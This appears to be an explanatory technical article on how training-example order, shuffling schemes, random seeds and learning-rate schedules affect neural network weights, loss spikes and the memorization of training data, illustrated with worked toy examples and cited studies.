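# How the order of training examples changes a neural network

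## Training order, shuffling and random seeds

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets the weights from examples. Training code works through the examples in small groups and changes the weights a little after each group. The training order is the sequence in which the examples come up. Two networks with the same design, starting weights and examples can finish with different weights, and can classify some inputs differently, only because their training orders differed. In *On Convergence of Incremental Gradient for Non-Convex Smooth Functions*, Koloskova, Doikov and colleagues (2023) trace studies of this effect back to at least the 1960s.

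### Loss, gradient and update

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the loss for one example as the difference between the network's prediction and the correct answer. The training code combines these losses over a group of examples, called a batch. The gradient of the combined loss has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Moving every weight a short distance against its gradient therefore lowers the loss.

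An exact gradient would take in the whole training set before every step, which is very slow. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of an online textbook, does the arithmetic for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the 1.28 million pictures of the ImageNet dataset. Ninety passes in batches of 256 give 450,000 updates. The same number of updates from the full dataset would cost 5,000 times as much computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one batch instead and moves the weights at once:

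$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla f_i(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights before step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch of $b$ examples at that step, and $\nabla f_i(w_t)$ for the gradient of the loss on example $i$ at those weights. The factor $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, or step size. An epoch is one full pass over the training set.

A learning-rate schedule is a rule for changing $\eta_t$ during the run. If the rate stays constant, the weights usually keep jittering around a minimum, since each batch pulls in a slightly different direction. *Dive into Deep Learning* shows that for a simple bowl-shaped loss and small steps, halving the rate halves the variance of the jitter. Most schedules therefore lower the rate towards the end. A common one for transformers (the design behind most language models) is warmup-stable-decay, which raises the rate, holds it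 and then lowers it. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* describes this final decay as crucial to the best performance. The same gradient moves the weights further when the learning rate is high, so an example's effect on the weights depends partly on when it appears in the run.

### Four ways to set the order

The SGD of theory and the SGD of training code are slightly different algorithms, as Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, points out. Theorists mostly analyse a version that draws each example independently from the whole dataset. Code mostly follows a permutation, an order in which every example appears exactly once. There are four schemes in all:

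- **Fixed order.** Every epoch follows the same predetermined permutation. The optimization literature calls this the incremental gradient method. The order can be the one in which the data happened to arrive, or, as *Random Reshuffling* (2020) notes, an adversary can choose it.
- **Single shuffle.** The code draws one random permutation before training and repeats it in every epoch.
- **Random reshuffling.** The code draws a new random permutation for every epoch.
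- **Sampling with replacement.** The code draws each example independently. An "epoch" then only means as many draws as there are examples.

With four examples, A to D, and batches of one, two epochs could run like this:

| Scheme | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Possible two-epoch sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | A B C D | A B C D | 1 |
| Single shuffle | C A D B | C A D B | 24 |
| Random reshuffling | C A D B | B D A C | 576 |
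| Sampling with replacement | B D B A | C A A D | 65,536 |

In the last row, the first epoch contains B twice and omits C. The chance that an epoch sampled this way omits a given example is 32% with four examples and approaches 37% in a large dataset. The permutation schemes include every example once per epoch, but they space the repeats differently. Under a fixed order or a single shuffle, each example returns every four steps. Under random reshuffling, the spacing varies. B appears twice in a row at the boundary between the two epochs, while C reappears after seven steps.

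The data loader in PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, keeps the stored order in every epoch unless the user turns shuffling on, in which case it reshuffles at every epoch. Theorists have long studied which scheme lowers the loss fastest. Liu proves that, on smooth convex (bowl-shaped) losses, the guaranteed rate for random reshuffling is never of a worse order than the rate for independent draws.

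### Why the order matters at all

A toy network with a single weight $w$, starting at 0, shows why order matters. Let examples A and B each have the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, with its minimum at $w=1$, and let C and D each have the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$, with its minimum at $w=-1$. The total loss over all four examples is lowest at $w=0$. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update moves $w$ halfway to the minimum of the current example's loss.

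| Order | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.125 | −0.5625 |
| A C B D | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.375 | −0.3125 |
| D C B A | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.125 | 0.5625 |

The data, the starting weight and the learning rate are the same in every row, and the epoch ends in three different places.

If the code computed all four gradients at the starting weight before applying any of them, the order of the examples would not matter. At $w=0$ the gradients are −1, −1, +1 and +1, which sum to zero in any order, so the epoch would end at 0. SGD instead computes each gradient at the weight left by the previous step. After A has moved the weight to 0.5, the gradient on C is 1.5, where it would have been 1 at the start. Order affects the result only because each step changes the weights at which the next gradient is computed.

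The order of examples within a batch makes no difference apart from rounding, because they are all processed with the same weights. Shuffling still matters because it decides which examples share a batch. Small steps also weaken the effect of order. When the learning rate is cut fiftyfold to 0.01, the order A B C D leaves the toy weight at about −0.0004, a displacement about 1,400 times smaller than before. Kim, Cha and Yun (2025), in *Incremental Gradient Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow*, describe an epoch over a permutation as an approximation of gradient descent on the whole dataset, with an error that builds up within the epoch. Proving that this error is small requires assuming steps short enough that the weights do not move far during the epoch.

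### Random orders and structured orders

Asking whether training order matters can mean asking how much results vary between random orders, or what a particular, deliberately structured order does. Structured orders include grouping examples by class, putting old data before new, training on one task after another, and using a sequence chosen by an attacker. People often answer one of these questions with evidence about the other.

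Over all random shuffles of A, B, C and D, the toy network's weight after one epoch ranges from −0.5625 to 0.5625, which answers the first question. The average weight is exactly 0. The second question concerns a single row of the table, such as A B C D, where the weight always ends at −0.5625.

With more data, a structured order can have a much larger effect than the choice of random shuffle. For a hundred examples, fifty of each kind, and a learning rate of 0.1, random shuffles scatter the final weight around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Fifty examples of the first kind followed by fifty of the second leave the weight at −0.99, while strict alternation leaves it at about −0.05. A random shuffle produces the two-block order about once in $10^{29}$ attempts, so trying more seeds would never find it in practice. A small spread between shuffles therefore does not rule out a large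 effect from a structured order, and a very bad result with sorted data does not show that the choice of shuffle matters much. Koloskova and colleagues take the contrast between blocks and alternation from *Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence* (Mohtashami, Stich and Jaggi, 2022). Mohtashami and colleagues observe that earlier guarantees for fixed orders held for the worst possible order and so could not distinguish a good order from a bad one, although a well-chosen fixed order can in some cases beat random reshuffling.

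*A Unified Convergence Analysis for Shuffling-Type Gradient Methods* (2020) compared random reshuffling, a single shuffle and a fixed order on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, always from the same starting weights. Each random scheme had ten runs with different seeds, while the fixed order had one run because its order was not random. The width of the band around a random scheme's curve is evidence about how much results vary between random orders, and the distance between the curves is evidence about how the structure of the order affects training.

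### What a seed controls

Order is only one of several things that change between training runs, so measuring how much results vary between random orders requires keeping the others fixed. Summers and Dinneen (2021) list the usual sources of variation in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. Most of them use a pseudo-random number generator, a routine whose output is completely determined by a starting number called the seed.

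| Source of randomness | What changes between runs | Does a seed control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The random values before the first step | Yes, the initialization seed |
| Data order | The permutation, and so the contents of each batch | Yes, the data-order seed |
| Augmentation | Random alterations of the examples, such as crops and mirror images | Yes |
| Dropout | Which parts of the network the code switches off at each step, a guard against overfitting | Yes |
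| Hardware arithmetic | Rounding, when a processor adds the same numbers in a different sequence | No |

Many programs set one seed for every source of randomness, so the sources can't be varied separately. If the starting weights and the shuffle draw on the same stream of random numbers, adding a layer to the network uses up more of the stream and changes the data order as well. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) reports that studies often treat starting weights and data order as a single factor. Such runs can't show which of the two caused a difference. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, avoided this by using separate seeds for starting weights, order and augmentation. When he fixed the augmentation seed and varied the order seed, the network received the same set of altered images in a different sequence.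 Summers and Dinneen also varied each source separately, across a hundred runs, while holding the others constant, and found a similar spread of results from each.

Setting a random seed does not remove the variation caused by hardware arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the grouping of a sum can change its value. For example, $(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 1$ gives 1, while $10^{20} + (-10^{20} + 1)$ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many parallel units, which may finish in a different order each time. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, the outputs of a single operation differed by 0.003%. Users can switch this behaviour off, but in Summers and Dinneen's case that made the operations about 15% slower.

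Whether repeated training runs can be made identical depends on the hardware and software. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) points out that equal starting weights and equal batches would give identical models if the GPU added no randomness of its own. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) removed all disagreement between repeated runs on an ordinary processor (CPU), but not on the accelerators normally used for training. Jordan, however, got the same network every time once he had fixed his three seeds. These results are compatible because some operations have a deterministic version and others do not. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) describes a setting that uses deterministic versions where they exist and stops with an error at operations known to lack one. PyTorch still does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms.

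Data order can also vary when the seed is fixed. PyTorch's data loader can prepare batches in several parallel processes, and it normally delivers them in sequence. Users can turn off this ordering, but according to the documentation, doing so can harm reproducibility.

Fixing every seed is also the wrong choice for some purposes, such as comparing methods. A single fixed seed gives only one of the possible results, and one method may look better than another because of that seed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends randomizing as many sources of variation as possible in such comparisons, including data order.

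### Where order arises in practice

In the textbook case, a network trains on a shuffled dataset for many epochs. If the code reshuffles the data before each epoch, every example comes up early in some epochs and late in others, so none stays in a bad position for long.

Large language models get much less of this averaging. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of their training, developers go through a huge body of text only once or a few times. With a single pass, the text is ordered only once, so a single shuffle and random reshuffling are the same. The model may never see a document from near the start again, and whatever it learned from that document has to survive all the later updates.

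After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller, more specialised data, often in several stages. One stage might teach it to follow instructions and a later one to refuse dangerous requests. Developers may shuffle the examples within each stage, but they choose the order of the stages.

Reinforcement learning has no finished dataset to shuffle. An agent, a program that learns by acting and receiving rewards, produces its own examples. Its weights determine its actions, which determine the data it gets next, so an early update can change the content of later data as well as its position. Many agents store past experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) extends the choice between reshuffling and sampling with replacement to replay buffers, but both can only reorder experience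 the agent has already had.

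## How the order of two batches changes the weights

When the steps are small, a short formula gives the difference that swapping two consecutive batches makes to the weights.

### Swapping two batches

Let $\theta$ be a network's weights just before the two updates, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two batch losses at $\theta$. Each gradient changes as the weights move, at a rate given by the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, contains this rate for every pair of weights. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the Hessians of the two batch losses at $\theta$.

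Suppose batch 1 comes first. At a constant learning rate $\eta$, the first update moves the weights by $-\eta g_1$. By the time batch 2 comes up, this movement has changed its gradient from $g_2$ to approximately $g_2 - \eta H_2 g_1$. The second update subtracts $\eta$ times the changed gradient, so the weights end at

$$\theta_{12} = \theta - \eta(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2 g_1 + O(\eta^3)$$

where $O(\eta^3)$ stands for leftover terms that shrink at least as fast as $\eta^3$. The opposite order exchanges the labels and gives $\theta_{21} = \theta - \eta(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_1 g_2 + O(\eta^3)$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

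$$\theta_{12} - \theta_{21} = \eta^2 (H_2 g_1 - H_1 g_2) + O(\eta^3)$$

The two orders share the part proportional to $\eta$. They differ only in how far each batch's update changes the other batch's gradient.

For a network with one weight, let the first batch have the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$ and the second $\frac{3}{2}(\theta+1)^2$. At $\theta = 0$ the gradients are −1 and 3, and the curvatures are 1 and 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two orders run as follows:

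| Order | First gradient | Weight after step 1 | Second gradient | Weight after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | −1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | −0.23 |
| 2, then 1 | 3 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.17 |

The gap is −0.06. The formula gives $0.1^2 \times (3 \times (-1) - 1 \times 3)$, which is also −0.06. The match is exact because each loss has the same curvature everywhere. In a real network the curvature changes as the weights change, so the formula is an approximation.

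### When the order makes little difference

Two updates commute if they lead to the same weights in either order. To second order in $\eta$, this happens when $H_2 g_1 = H_1 g_2$. This condition holds if the two losses depend on separate sets of weights, since neither update changes the other's gradient. It also holds for a single weight if both losses are parabolas with the same minimum. If the second loss in the example were $\frac{3}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, one update would multiply the distance to the minimum by 0.9 and the other by 0.7, leaving 63% of it in either order. Two updates with equal gradients may still not commute, because the losses can have different curvatures.

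Halving the learning rate reduces the difference in weights caused by a single swap to a quarter of its size. But training then takes about twice as many steps to make the same progress, so the combined effect of many swaps falls only by about half.

### From one pair to a whole epoch

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the calculation to an epoch of $m$ batches:

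$$\theta_m = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{j} g_j + \eta^2 \sum_{j} \sum_{k<j} H_j g_k + O(m^3\eta^3)$$

Each pair of batches contributes the curvature of the later batch times the gradient of the earlier one. Reordering the batches changes this product only for pairs whose relative order flips. Swapping two neighbouring batches flips one pair, while reversing an epoch of 1,000 batches flips all 499,500 pairs.

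The double sum explains why the order A B C D, with a learning rate of 0.01, left the weight at about −0.0004 in the earlier toy network. All curvatures there are 1, so each gradient counts once for every example that comes after it. The gradient of A (−1) counts three times, that of B (−1) twice and that of C (+1) once, which adds up to −4. Multiplying by $0.01^2$ gives −0.0004.

The number of pairs grows with the square of $m$, so the approximation needs $m\eta$ to be small, which is much stricter than needing a small $\eta$. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) identifies the same double sum as the term an attacker can exploit.

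### What remains after averaging over orders

Smith and colleagues averaged the double sum over all orders of a fixed set of batches. Every order has a reverse, so each batch in a pair comes before the other in half of the orders. The average therefore contains half of every product $H_j g_k$ with $j \neq k$. It contains no products of a batch with itself, because each batch appears only once in an epoch.

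Those missing products separate shuffled SGD from gradient flow, the smooth path that descent would follow with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow on the full loss includes the self-products. Since $H_j g_j$ is half the gradient of $\|g_j\|^2$, leaving them out has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss. On average, an epoch of SGD follows gradient flow on

$$\tilde{C}(\theta) = C(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k} \|\nabla \hat{C}_k(\theta)\|^2$$

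where $C$ is the full loss and $\hat{C}_k$ the loss on batch $k$. The second term is an example of implicit regularization, a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training algorithm and that nobody wrote into the loss. It favours weights at which every batch has a small gradient over weights at which large batch gradients merely cancel out.

This penalty is the same for every shuffle, but two shuffles give different networks because each order's effect deviates from the average over all orders. Smith and colleagues describe a sequence that removes this deviation to second order. It runs one epoch and then repeats the same batches in reverse, so every pair occurs in both orders.

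They tested the penalty on image classifiers for CIFAR-10. With a learning rate of $2^{-9}$, too small for the best accuracy, adding the penalty explicitly to the loss raised test accuracy. The best penalty strength, $2^{-6}$, equalled the best learning rate for training without it. In another test, they made several small updates on each batch before moving to the next, which restores most of the self-products and should weaken the implicit penalty. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one update per batch to 88.8% with sixteen, even though the network trained with sixteen received sixteen times as many updates in total.

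The experiments are stronger evidence than the derivation, which requires $m\eta$ to be small. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or about 1,560 batches of 32, so $m\eta$ is about 24 at the best learning rate, $2^{-6}$. Smith and colleagues call the approximation extreme and accept that higher-order terms may matter. The form of the penalty is also unsettled. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) averages a different expansion over all shuffles and finds a pressure to align the gradients at the end of an epoch with those at its beginning, rather than a pressure to keep batch gradients small.

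### How a tiny difference grows

Suppose the weights of two copies of a network differ by a small gap, and both copies then train on identical batches. Each step multiplies the gap along a direction with curvature $h$ by about $1 - \eta h$. In a bowl-shaped loss with small steps, this factor is between 0 and 1, so the gap shrinks and later examples have more influence than earlier ones. In the worked example, each further pass over the two batches leaves 63% of the gap, so ten passes shrink it from −0.06 to about −0.0006.

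The loss of a network with hidden layers curves downwards in some directions. With a curvature of $h = -1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the gap by 1.1, so a hundred steps enlarge it by a factor of almost 14,000. A curvature above $2/\eta$ also enlarges the gap, because each step then overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started.

Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would make two training runs diverge. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice, with every source of randomness fixed, but changed one starting weight by a single bit in the second run, a difference on the order of $5 \times 10^{-10}$. After one epoch the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points, and after three epochs by 10.42 points (41.27% against 30.85%). Both finished training with accuracy close to 90%. Across a hundred runs with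 different one-bit changes, however, pairs of finished networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, the same share as for pairs trained with different data orders.

The same test on linear models, which have a bowl-shaped loss, changed no predictions. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back. Any disturbance to the weights makes networks diverge by about the same amount, so much of the difference between networks trained on two random shuffles has little to do with the specific orders.

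The factor $1 - \eta h$ does not predict how fast real networks drift apart. If the curvature stayed constant, the gap would grow exponentially. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tracked the distance between diverging copies throughout training and found no exponential growth. They do not say what determines the actual rate.

### Do different orders lead to different solutions?

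Two networks can have different weights and still lie in the same low-loss region. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested for this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random data order and augmentation. They then measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. The barrier is the rise in error above the average of the two ends. They counted the copies as linearly connected if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

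When the copies split at the very start, only a small network for handwritten digits passed the test. For all the larger networks, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. Later splits gave a different result:

| Network and dataset | Point from which copies end up linearly connected |
|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) | The start |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
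| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain this pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training two of the CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run after the split, and the result did not change. However, their experiment does not isolate the effect of data order, because the augmentation also varied.

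To isolate the effect of a single disturbance, Kwok and colleagues disturbed one of two copies of a network once, then trained both on identical batches with identical augmentation. One kind of disturbance was a scaled-down extra training step on a randomly drawn batch. At the start of training on CIFAR-10, a disturbance 0.01% the size of the starting weights produced a large barrier between the trained copies, and so did changing a single weight. The same disturbances had much less effect when applied just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, a disturbance had to be about 10% the size of the starting weights to produce a barrier.

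A barrier can also appear between two networks just because their layers hold the same neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tried to match up the neurons of the two copies, but the barriers did not shrink. They take this as a sign that the copies compute different functions, though a better matching method might still find a correspondence. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start, using larger batches, and making the network wider and shallower all reduced the sensitivity. Combining the more gradual start with the wider network reduced it further but did not remove it.

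Starting from a pretrained network usually makes training far more stable, though longer pretraining does not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five language tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. OLMo, a larger language model, also became less stable with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

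Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before letting the randomness differ, and the final accuracies still varied almost as much as when it differed from the start. This is compatible with such an early settling point because, as Kwok and colleagues note, linearly connected networks can still give different answers on individual examples. The early order helps decide which low region a network ends up in, and the later order still affects where in that region it stops.

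Training can be sensitive to tiny changes and still lose some information about its starting point. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the overall size of the random starting weights of a nine-layer image classifier. When they used SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128, test accuracy differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst starting sizes. Under a well-tuned recipe, with a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights, the difference disappeared. The experiment did not vary data order, but it shows that the training recipe determines how much of an early difference lasts.

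### Loss spikes

In the swap formula, a batch's effect depends on the weights when it arrives. Loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training, are a more dramatic example in large language models. *COPUS* (2026) reports that PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 of them. Its developers recovered by returning to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) from about 100 steps before the spike and skipping the batch that had triggered it.

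That remedy does not show whether the batches were harmful in themselves. In the PaLM paper (2022), Chowdhery and colleagues tested this by training on the batches around a spike, starting from a different, earlier checkpoint. No spike appeared, so they concluded that the batches caused a spike only in combination with a particular state of the weights.

Later work supports the conclusion but attributes more of the effect to the data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' paper on the language model OLMo 2, reports that batches at spikes often contained long runs of repeated text. The same text could cause a spike in one data order but not after reshuffling, or in a large model but not in a small one. Removing such text still made spikes rarer on average. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) should allow closer comparisons between models, since it releases logs and checkpoints for two pairs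 of language models trained on identical batches.

The effect of a batch depends on the optimizer's stored state as well as the weights. Most language models train with Adam, a variant of SGD that divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, attributes spikes to interactions between the data and this stored state. When a spike occurs, Ling's training code skips the update and puts the same data back into later batches at random, which makes sense only if the data is harmless at another time. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes a mechanism for these spikes. In a small transformer, the running average shrank before each of seven spikes, which made the steps longer. The spikes came when the curvature, adjusted for Adam's rescaling, stayed above the $2/\eta$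 threshold.

If the state of training is the main cause, skipping a batch should not help for long. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found that skipping the triggering batches and restoring Adam's earlier state only postponed the next spike. They provoked the spikes with unusually high learning rates in models far smaller than PaLM, so the result may not fully apply to PaLM. They also ran five matched pairs of training runs with the same seeds, giving one network in each pair adjustable scaling factors in its normalization layers, which keep the signals between layers at a steady size. That change alone greatly reduced the sudden spikes.

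## Why recent examples count more, and when early ones persist

The factor $1-\eta h$, which shrinks the gap between two copies of a network in a bowl-shaped loss, also shrinks each example's effect on the weights. For a network with one weight, simple algebra gives the exact size of that effect.

### The recency effect with one weight

Let the example at step $t$ have the loss $\frac{1}{2}h(w-x_t)^2$. Every example has the same curvature $h$ but its own target $x_t$. One SGD step gives

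$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta h (w_{t-1} - x_t) = (1-\eta h)\,w_{t-1} + \eta h\,x_t$$

Each step keeps a fraction $1-\eta h$ of the old value and mixes in a little of the new target. After $T$ steps,

$$w_T = (1-\eta h)^T w_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta h (1-\eta h)^{T-t}\, x_t$$

The coefficient of $x_t$ is that example's share of the result. With $\eta h = 0.01$, the last example has a share of 1%, and the share halves for every 69 steps further back. In a run of 1,000 steps, the last 100 examples account for about 63% of the result, while the first 100 account for less than 0.01%. This greater influence of late examples is called the recency effect. A smaller step size weakens it but also leaves more of the starting value in the result. At $\eta h = 0.001$, the half-life is 693 steps, and the starting value has a share of 37% after 1,000 steps.

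A falling learning rate can remove the effect. If $\eta h$ equals $1/t$ at step $t$, the first step sets $w$ to $x_1$, and after $T$ steps example $t$ has the share

$$\frac{1}{t}\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)=\frac{1}{t}\cdot\frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+1}{t+2}\cdots\frac{T-1}{T}=\frac{1}{T}$$

Early examples cause large steps that later steps mostly undo. Late examples cause small steps that survive almost whole, and the two effects cancel exactly. The final weight is the plain average of the targets, whatever their order. A rate that falls in a straight line to zero gives yet another pattern, in which examples from about two thirds of the way through count most:

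| Value of $\eta h$ over 1,000 steps | Share of steps 1–100 | Share of steps 601–700 | Share of steps 901–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.01 | 0.007% | 3% | 63% |
| $1/t$ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Straight line from 0.01 to 0 | 1% | 19% | 5% |

### Where the one-weight model fails

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use the same calculation for a network with many weights. Suppose the code leaves example $z$ out of the batch at step $t$ and changes nothing else. The final weights then shift by approximately

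$$\eta_t\left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\right]\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

where $\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$ is the example's gradient, $I$ the identity matrix and $H_k$ the Hessian of the batch at step $k$. With one weight and a constant curvature, the bracket reduces to a power of $1-\eta h$.

In a deep network, however, the curvature differs between directions, so there is no single half-life. If $\eta h$ is 0.01 in one direction and 0.0001 in another, the half-lives are 69 and about 6,900 steps. For the same reason, a $1/t$ schedule can equalize the shares in only one direction. In a direction with $c$ times that direction's curvature, example $t$ gets a share roughly proportional to $t^{c-1}$, so later examples count more if $c > 1$ and earlier ones count more if $c < 1$.

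In the one-weight model, every example also changes the same weight. In a large network, two unrelated examples can have nearly perpendicular gradients, so training on one does little to undo the effect of the other. The curvature also changes during training and can be negative, and an early difference grows when it is. Finally, the learning rate alone does not determine the step size under Adam.

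The model does identify what matters: how far an example moved the weights, and how much of that movement later updates undid.

### Measuring influence by time of exposure

Wang and colleagues used their formula to score each training example, combining the predicted shift in the weights with the gradient of the loss on a test example. The score estimates how much the test loss would change if the example had been left out of a single training step. Influence functions, an older method, use only the final weights, so they give two identical examples the same score wherever they appeared in training. To compare the methods, Wang and colleagues retrained a small handwritten-digit network without individual examples and measured the actual effects. Their scores ranked these effects well, while the influence function estimates correlated only weakly with the effects.

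They then measured influence while training Pythia-410M, an open language model with published data and checkpoints, on 1% of its usual text collection, the Pile. They divided each score by the learning rate to show the influence of a step of standard size. Influence was very high for a brief period at the start, then low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end.

The late rise is the recency effect. Wang and colleagues attribute the early peak to gradients that start very large and shrink so quickly that later updates only partly undo the first ones. They also found that an example loses the most influence when similar examples follow it. An early text on quantum computing, for example, keeps its influence unless many later texts cover the same subject.

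A training experiment supports the curve. Wang and colleagues selected batches whose gradients matched those of a validation batch, and varied when in training they did this. Selecting in the first 2,000 iterations and after iteration 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting throughout. Selecting only in the opening period, less than 4% of training, gave about half the gain of selecting throughout. These results do not depend on the formula, which treats training with Adam as if it were SGD.

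Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, find instead that batches in the middle of training contribute most. They measure a batch's contribution by how much its update reduces the squared distance to the run's final weights. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, the average contribution was largest around step 40,000 of 143,000 and then declined. Before about step 70,000, almost all examples pushed the model towards its final weights, but near the end 8–10% of examples pushed it away from them.

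The two results are consistent because an example can move the weights far towards their final values without having much lasting influence on them. In the one-weight model with a constant rate and every target equal to 1, a run that starts at 0 moves furthest in its first step, even though the first example has the smallest share in the final weight. The measure also depends on the chosen endpoint. Replacing the final weights with those from step 140,000 barely changed the ranking of examples, but using much earlier checkpoints changed it a lot.

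Nishida and colleagues also tested whether the pattern depended on the random seeds. They used versions of a 160-million-weight Pythia model that differed only in data order or only in starting weights, with three runs of each kind. In every run, literary texts contributed relatively more early in training, and scientific and technical texts contributed relatively more later. Changing the data order altered the curves somewhat more than changing the starting weights did, but three runs per condition are too few to measure the difference well.

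### How memorized examples fade

A more direct test is to insert a distinctive example at a known step and check how long the model retains it. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) did this for image, speech and language models in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*. They trained one model with the inserted examples and one without, continued training both on ordinary data, and then tried to tell which model had been trained on the inserted examples.

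The speech model trained on made-up secrets, called canaries, which each appeared 20 times in the data and were removed after 50,000 steps. Exposure measures how easy a secret is to guess, and it rises by one point each time the number of guesses needed to find the secret halves. It fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the next 10,000 steps, so finding a secret took about 330 times as many guesses. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, barely above the level for canaries that the model had never trained on. A language model with 110 million weights forgot its canaries within 10,000 steps. Repeated examples and unusual ones were forgotten more slowly.

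The learning rate affected the image model as the one-weight model predicts. The rate fell tenfold at epoch 60. Examples inserted just before the drop faded much more slowly than those inserted just after it, because the earlier examples had caused full-sized steps and the later steps that could undo them were ten times smaller.

Whether an example counts as forgotten also depends on what the observer knows. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker a small classifier's whole training set and exact batch order. The attacker replayed the training with and without an example, and could tell with 97% accuracy whether the model had trained on it, even long after its last use. The example still affected the weights, but anyone who did not know the later data could not separate the example's effect from the effect of that data.

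Later experiments on language models confirm the fading. *Hubble* (2025) reports that models that saw test passages only early in training did worse on memorization tests than models that saw them late. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses could be extracted from models during training and found that the models constantly forgot some and memorized others, so the choice of checkpoint to release partly determines which addresses leak. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning experiments at OpenAI in which a few repeats very late in training could leave a stronger trace than many more repeats earlier.

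The most controlled measurement comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining in the developers' own data order, but inserted 7,814 documents, each chosen by coin flip from a matched pair. They then compared the new model with the developers' released model, which was trained on the same sequence without the insertions. The effect of an insertion is the change in the document's log-likelihood per token from the released model to the new one, minus the same change for its held-out partner.

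The saved checkpoints showed that the effect of early documents faded, but this was not visible in the finished model, where documents from early in the stage had about as strong an effect as late ones. For documents inserted before update 4,000, the effect peaked at 0.0843 and fell to 21% of that peak by the end, or about 0.018. For documents inserted after update 20,000, it peaked at 0.0217 and fell to 82% of that peak, also about 0.018.

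The learning rate fell linearly to zero over this stage, so later documents caused smaller changes, but fewer and smaller updates followed them. These two effects approximately cancelled in this real run, as they do under the $1/t$ schedule. Banaei and colleagues warn that another schedule would not give the same balance. They also cannot fully separate the effect of the learning rate from that of a document's position in the data.

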